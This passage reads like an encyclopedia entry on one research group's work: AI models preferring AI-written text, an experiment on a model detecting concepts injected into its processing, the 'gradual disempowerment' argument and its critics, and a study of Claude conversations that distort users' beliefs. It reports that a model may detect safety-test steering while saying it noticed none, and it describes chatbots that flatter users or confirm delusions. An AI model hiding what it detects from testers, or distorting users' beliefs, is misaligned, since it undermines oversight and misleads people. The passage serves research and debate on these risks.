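| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap was 53 percentage points for products with GPT-4's descriptions, but 11 to 17 points for papers. For films, it was 12 points with GPT-4's summaries and disappeared with GPT-3.5's. The product result is therefore much stronger evidence than the other two.

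The human comparison is the weakest part of the study. It relied on 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, and Laurito and colleagues call it preliminary. The assistants weren't real buyers, and the models might have responded to useful information that the assistants missed. The team also used only one prompt for each type of choice, and all five models date from 2023 or 2024. The data can't show whether the models responded to AI prose itself or to the absence of signs of a writer's class, nationality or other social identity.

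Some models also tend to choose whichever text comes first. GPT-4 did so in 73% of its film choices. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this habit from favouring either the human or the AI text, but it can still make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model automatically takes the first text 80% of the time and otherwise picks the AI text 90% of the time. It will pick the AI text only 58% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9).

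Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from 21,828 valid trials and matched every published figure for the models. He then tested whether models favour their own writing over that of other models. Across the three types of item, the estimated advantage was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The test would have detected a five-point advantage 97% of the time, so any favouritism towards a model's own text is probably small. But the models all favoured AI-written text in general, and each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time. According to Żatuchin, this matters to sellers because a single text could appeal to all the models.

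Laurito and colleagues expect that if companies use models to screen applications or offers, people will need AI help with their writing to avoid a disadvantage. This would add a cost for those who can pay for the help and a barrier for those who can't. They also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents trade mostly with one another and gradually push people out of the economy, a concern that *Gradual Disempowerment* develops. The experiment measured neither effect, but the preference it found could contribute to both if newer models share it and businesses let models make the choices.

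### Research in 2026 and staff

ACS also studies individual models. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Pearson-Vogel, Vanek, Raymond Douglas and Kulveit tested whether a language model can detect interference with its own processing. They injected a concept into a Qwen model with about 32 billion parameters while it processed the earlier part of a text, and later asked the model whether it had noticed anything.

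By default, the model answered that there had been no injection. The researchers then used the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate computations into the words they would produce if processing stopped there, and found clear signs of detection that weakened in the last layers before the answer. Giving the model a document beforehand that argued AI introspection is possible raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. False positives rose by only 0.6%, which suggests the document did not simply make the model more inclined to answer yes.

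The model could also partly identify which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Its answers carried 0.61 bits of information about the concept without the document and 1.05 bits with it, while perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would require about 3.17 bits (log₂ 9). Pearson-Vogel and colleagues conclude that such abilities are easy to overlook. This matters for safety tests that steer a model by altering its internal state, because the model may be able to detect the alteration even when it reports none.

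MATS lists Kulveit as the group's principal investigator. In December 2025 the Center for Theoretical Study's page *Natural and artificial intelligence* listed him as coordinator of this research, with Gavenčiak, Böhm, Clem von Stengel, Nora Ammann and Marek Hudík as contributors. The list is probably incomplete or out of date, because Theia Pearson-Vogel, Martin Vanek and Douglas, who are not on it, all gave ACS as their affiliation in early 2026. It is unclear how many of these nine people work at ACS full-time or were still there in December 2026.

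## The gradual disempowerment argument and its critics

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply ACS's broad view of alignment to a world in which AI does most of the work that people do now. Kulveit and Douglas, who was then at Telic Research, contributed equally. Their co-authors were Nora Ammann of ACS and the British research funder ARIA, Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute and Metaculus, David Krueger of Mila and the University of Montreal, and David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto. In July 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published a version as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Position papers argue for a view, so acceptance means the reviewers found the argument worth discussing, but they did not necessarily agree with it.

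### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues claim that existing institutions are fairly well aligned with what people want and that nothing guarantees they will remain so, but they don't claim that these institutions are just.

People keep institutions aligned in two ways. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment comes from the institutions' need for human work and cooperation. If AI takes over the work, both weaken, and institutions can drift away from what people want. Where an institution already rewards harm, as when an app earns more by being addictive, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. The drift also spreads, because a company can spend its profits on lobbying and then profit from the new laws. If enough institutions drift together, people lose the ability to command resources or influence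 events, and perhaps eventually to feed themselves. The paper counts this as an existential catastrophe even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it. Customers can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to earn a living, and they can pay for it mainly because someone else needs their own work. None of them has to care about the others. Explicit alignment also often depends on people's work being needed. A strike, for example, only works if the employer can't easily replace the strikers.

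### The economy, culture and states

In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70%. The economy therefore consists mostly of people producing things for other people. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know what to calculate. AI may eventually do both. Firms that insisted on human oversight would then lose to faster rivals, and people would stop training for jobs they expected to disappear.

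The change could be hard to see coming. The paper includes a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete. The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) similarly concluded that, in the long run, if computers can do all economically valuable work, labour's share of GDP converges to zero and wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to replace a worker.

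Kulveit and colleagues base their argument about culture on the theory of cultural evolution, in which ideas and customs compete to spread. Harmful ideas can spread too, but they have always needed living people to carry them, so a sect that forbade its members to grow food would soon die out. If AI systems can create, transmit and consume ideas, an idea could survive without benefiting people, or even while destroying them. AI could also produce new variants of harmful ideas faster than societies learn to resist them.

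The paper's early example is Sydney, the Bing chatbot persona. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, and the behaviour spread mostly through people who found Sydney entertaining. The case illustrates how a pattern can pass from one model to another, but not how it could spread without human interest.

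States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged governments to fund schools and extend political rights. It also limits repression, because police and soldiers can refuse orders. Automated security forces would weaken that limit, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it grew.

The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which fund themselves largely from sources such as oil instead of taxes. A government that doesn't need to tax its citizens has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the oil money to keep elites and the army loyal. Oil states still need human soldiers and officials, so an automated state could ignore its citizens far more. But this outcome isn't inevitable. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one.

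### Why one system may fail to correct another

Even a healthy state might not be able to fully repair a failing economy. Suppose AI has taken most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but people now rely on the state for their income, and the state no longer needs their labour or taxes. Workers who opposed the government could once withhold both. People living on state payments have little such leverage, and the government can stop paying them.

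Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of alignment from the economy to the state. The burden can also shift from culture to the state. A government that protects people from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read and hear. Giving citizens more direct control of the government might restrain it, but would also make it more vulnerable to whatever the culture had come to favour.

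The researcher Tom Davidson, who wrote the most detailed critique of the paper, wondered why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep one another healthy, since they start out fairly healthy. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the links between them can transmit harm as easily as help. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money to influence both laws and public attitudes. All three are also under the same pressure to replace people with something cheaper and more capable. They could therefore make one another worse, but the paper doesn't estimate whether the harmful influences would be stronger than the helpful ones.

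### Who controls the capital?

The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which 60 go to wages and 40 to the owners of capital. AI then raises output to 300, but wages fall to 15. Labour's share falls from 60% to 5%, and capital earns 285. If people own all the capital, total human income has tripled. A collapse in wages therefore doesn't establish that humanity as a whole is disempowered without a further premise about who controls capital.

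If a fraction x of capital income escapes human control, people receive 15 + 285(1 − x). At x = 50% they receive 157.5, which is more than the original 100 but only about half of output, so they are disempowered in relative terms. Their income falls below 100 only when x exceeds about 70%.

The distribution among people matters much sooner, while humans still control everything. If wages are spread evenly and a tenth of the population owns all the capital, the other nine tenths lose three quarters of their income. Their income falls from 54 to 13.5, while the owners' income rises from 46 to 286.5.

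Davidson's main objection is similar. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argued that people will own the capital by default and can have AI invest it for them. Even if AIs earned wages, competition from new copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax whatever was left. He agreed that ordinary people could lose power this way, but thought that owners and political leaders would keep theirs unless the AI was misaligned. He considered scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI coherent, but perhaps ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

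Kulveit replied that property and taxation both depend on the state, so people who live on capital need the state to remain aligned. Davidson pointed out that property already depends entirely on the state. Someone answering on Kulveit's behalf said that a person who loses their savings today can still work, but a person with no other income may starve. The same person added that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in the leading private AI companies. Davidson saw this as another reason to expect power to concentrate among the people who could invest.

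Kulveit developed his argument in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, a February 2026 post. He wrote that a property right is often a row in a database that has value only while a state is willing and able to enforce it. Economists usually take this enforcement for granted and assume that only people consume and that their preferences are fairly stable. He compared people dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents, who can change what she wants by persuading her or showing her something new.

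He also warned about analyses that rest on many such assumptions. If ten of them were independent and each had a 60% chance of being right, all ten would be right only 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰). The same calculation applies to his own side's arguments. Six independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being true, would all be true only 26% of the time. The claims in *Gradual Disempowerment* are not independent, so 26% is not an estimate of the chance that they are all true, but the paper gives no probabilities of its own.

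### Would leaders and owners lose power too?

Davidson found it hard to see how the leaders of America, China and a few AI companies could all lose control, because they would be few enough to coordinate and aligned AI advisers would warn them.

Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how large institutions work, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. If the US government's AI systems are aligned with the government as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer make. If the systems are aligned with the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Kulveit gives the British monarch as an example of someone with formal power but no real power. The tax authority still collects revenue in the monarch's name. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't notice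 the problem and change the AI's goals.

Another commenter objected that kings hadn't lost power gradually and quietly. Charles I tried to overrule Parliament and was beheaded, and James II was overthrown. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to these two. The commenter thought this looked more like a violent AI takeover than gradual disempowerment.

The two sides also disagreed about culture. Davidson argued that people with money would remain the main customers and would reward culture that was good for them. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what customers want. For example, he said, people in India and Pakistan influence Elon Musk through anonymous social media accounts, though he is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson answered that people would own the AIs producing the culture. But owners may care more about profit than about the audience's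 welfare, as the market for clickbait suggests.

Some of the dispute is over what "misalignment" means. Kulveit said the argument holds even if AI does what its developers want and resolves conflicts between their wants tolerably well. He conceded that it would fail if "aligned" meant that AI carried out humanity's considered wishes. They also disagree on substance, because even under the weaker definition Davidson was much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI.

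Davidson concluded that much of the work could wait, because a gradual problem gives society time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. One of the paper's co-authors doubted that people would use the time well. Leaders might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards, which would put pressure on their rivals to do the same. The co-author worried more that safe AI might perform much worse than unsafe AI, so that competitors would decline to use a known solution. Davidson regarded handing power to AI that doesn't represent human interests as a form of misalignment.

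Davidson also tried to make the best case for the paper. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs sell AIs that flatter their users and play down distant risks. People gradually adopt beliefs that justify giving AI more control, and those who object own too little to change the outcome. He found the scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still less likely than the alternatives.

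The replies give good reasons to think that legal ownership doesn't guarantee control. They are weaker on why every owner and leader would lose control, and several of them suggest that a small group of people would hold power instead. That would still be a disaster for almost everyone, but it calls for different precautions, such as preventing coups and spreading ownership of capital.

In a comment on Kulveit's forum post *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Matthew Barnett suggested that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial ethical perspective, and compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. The paper cites the same history as a warning that owning capital at the start of rapid growth isn't enough to keep power. Both uses are consistent, but the aristocrats lost power to other people. Whether losing power to AI would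 be acceptable depends partly on whether AI systems have lives that matter morally.

### Resistance and conflict

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences in Prague, doubts that people would let this happen without protest. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes the danger worse. He thinks both treat technology as the main cause of events and people as onlookers.

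Jedlička describes several ways society could change the course of AI. People act on their beliefs about a technology, whether or not they are right, just as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. People who lose work or autonomy may organise against AI, while others defend it because their livelihoods depend on it. Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, so he doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", in the paper's words.

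His term "social singularity" describes a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, before the technology arrives. For instance, fear of losing control could bring to power a government that bans the most advanced systems, in which case predicting disempowerment would have helped prevent it.

Jedlička is right that the paper says little about organised opposition, but Kulveit and colleagues do argue that automated policing could stop unrest, and that countries which give up the economic benefits of AI may fall behind those that don't. Jedlička's historical cases show more clearly that people resisted than that they succeeded. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–1812 and farm labourers did so in the 1830s, but he acknowledges that the direct effects were often short-lived. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 to demand rules on the use of AI,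 and they relied on the bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. Resistance may therefore work best early, while employers and governments still need people. Jedlička doesn't estimate how likely it is to succeed, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a revolt.

### Evidence from Claude conversations

In January 2026 Douglas, by then at ACS, and Duvenaud published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain et al., 2026), a study of disempowerment, with two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. Since a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, they mostly measured the potential for these harms. A conversation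 in which Claude confirms a user's delusion has severe potential for reality distortion, even if the user later dismisses the answer.

The team used Claude models to screen and rate 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. On a four-level scale, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human rating, which is a lenient test. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgments and actions was less common. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would still be 76,000.

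Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software. Some users said they had sent a message Claude wrote for them and immediately regretted it. The team found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted action in 0.018%. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

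Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, so training models on such ratings could encourage disempowering answers. However, the team also used one of Anthropic's preference models, which score answers during training, to choose among responses to 360 test prompts. Selecting more strongly for high-scoring responses neither clearly raised nor lowered the rate of disempowering answers.

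Flagged interactions also became more common over the year, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the team couldn't identify the cause of the rise. Different people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

None of this tests the claim about institutions. The team examined conversations one at a time and didn't follow users' lives, let alone companies or governments. An accountant could lose her job to AI even if all her conversations with Claude were accurate and helpful, and users whom Claude misleads may keep their jobs and political influence. Sharma and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment could occur with or without the individual kind. They suggest the two could be linked if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects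 human values less well, but they didn't measure whether this is happening.

### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, but they proposed four kinds of work towards one.

To measure human influence, governments could track AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. *Gradual Disempowerment* also called for monitoring AI's influence on its users, which *Who's in Charge?* begins to do. Sharma and colleagues also point to HumanAgencyBench, a 2025 test of how often AI assistants support human agency. Measures for whole institutions are harder to design, because a minister who signs whatever an AI drafts would still count as a human decision-maker.

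Options for limiting AI's influence include requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue. According to the paper, these are likely to be mostly stopgaps, because the more valuable the forbidden uses are, the more companies and countries will want to evade the rules.

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) has since developed the tax proposal. It cites a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise from labour taxes, as a share of GDP: (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is capital's share of income and ε describes how sensitive the taxable labour base is to tax. With ε = 1, if labour's share fell from 60% to 5%, as in the earlier example, the maximum would fall from 37.5% of GDP to 4.8%.

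To replace some of this revenue, Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the tokens an AI model processes for final customers. At a rate of 10%, a provider would owe ten cents on each dollar of tokens it billed. The country where people use the model would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also benefit. Cloud firms would check the reported numbers, but models that companies run on their own hardware remain an unsolved problem.

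Such a tax could pay for public services, but it would also make governments depend on AI revenue much as rentier states depend on oil. Irwin and colleagues recognise that states could lose their incentive to look after citizens, and want the tax in place before that happens. Davidson addresses the dependence more directly in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, suggesting that the state use AI taxes to give everyone capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income without needing new payments every year, though they would still need the state to protect their property.

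Kulveit and colleagues suggest strengthening human influence through faster and more representative democratic processes, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at machine speed. A delegate would help only if it stayed loyal to its user and if institutions still had a reason to listen to it.

"Gradual Disempowerment" calls for research on how to preserve human values and agency in a civilisation of interacting people, institutions and AIs, which is close to ACS's original agenda. A 2025 paper by Joe Edelman and others, including Duvenaud, addresses part of this problem. Sharma and colleagues summarise it as arguing that ranked preferences and unstructured text are inadequate ways to represent values when training AI, and that richer, more structured models are needed. Better descriptions of what people value could help designers of AI and institutions,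 but they wouldn't by themselves give a government or company a reason to act on those values once it no longer needed people.
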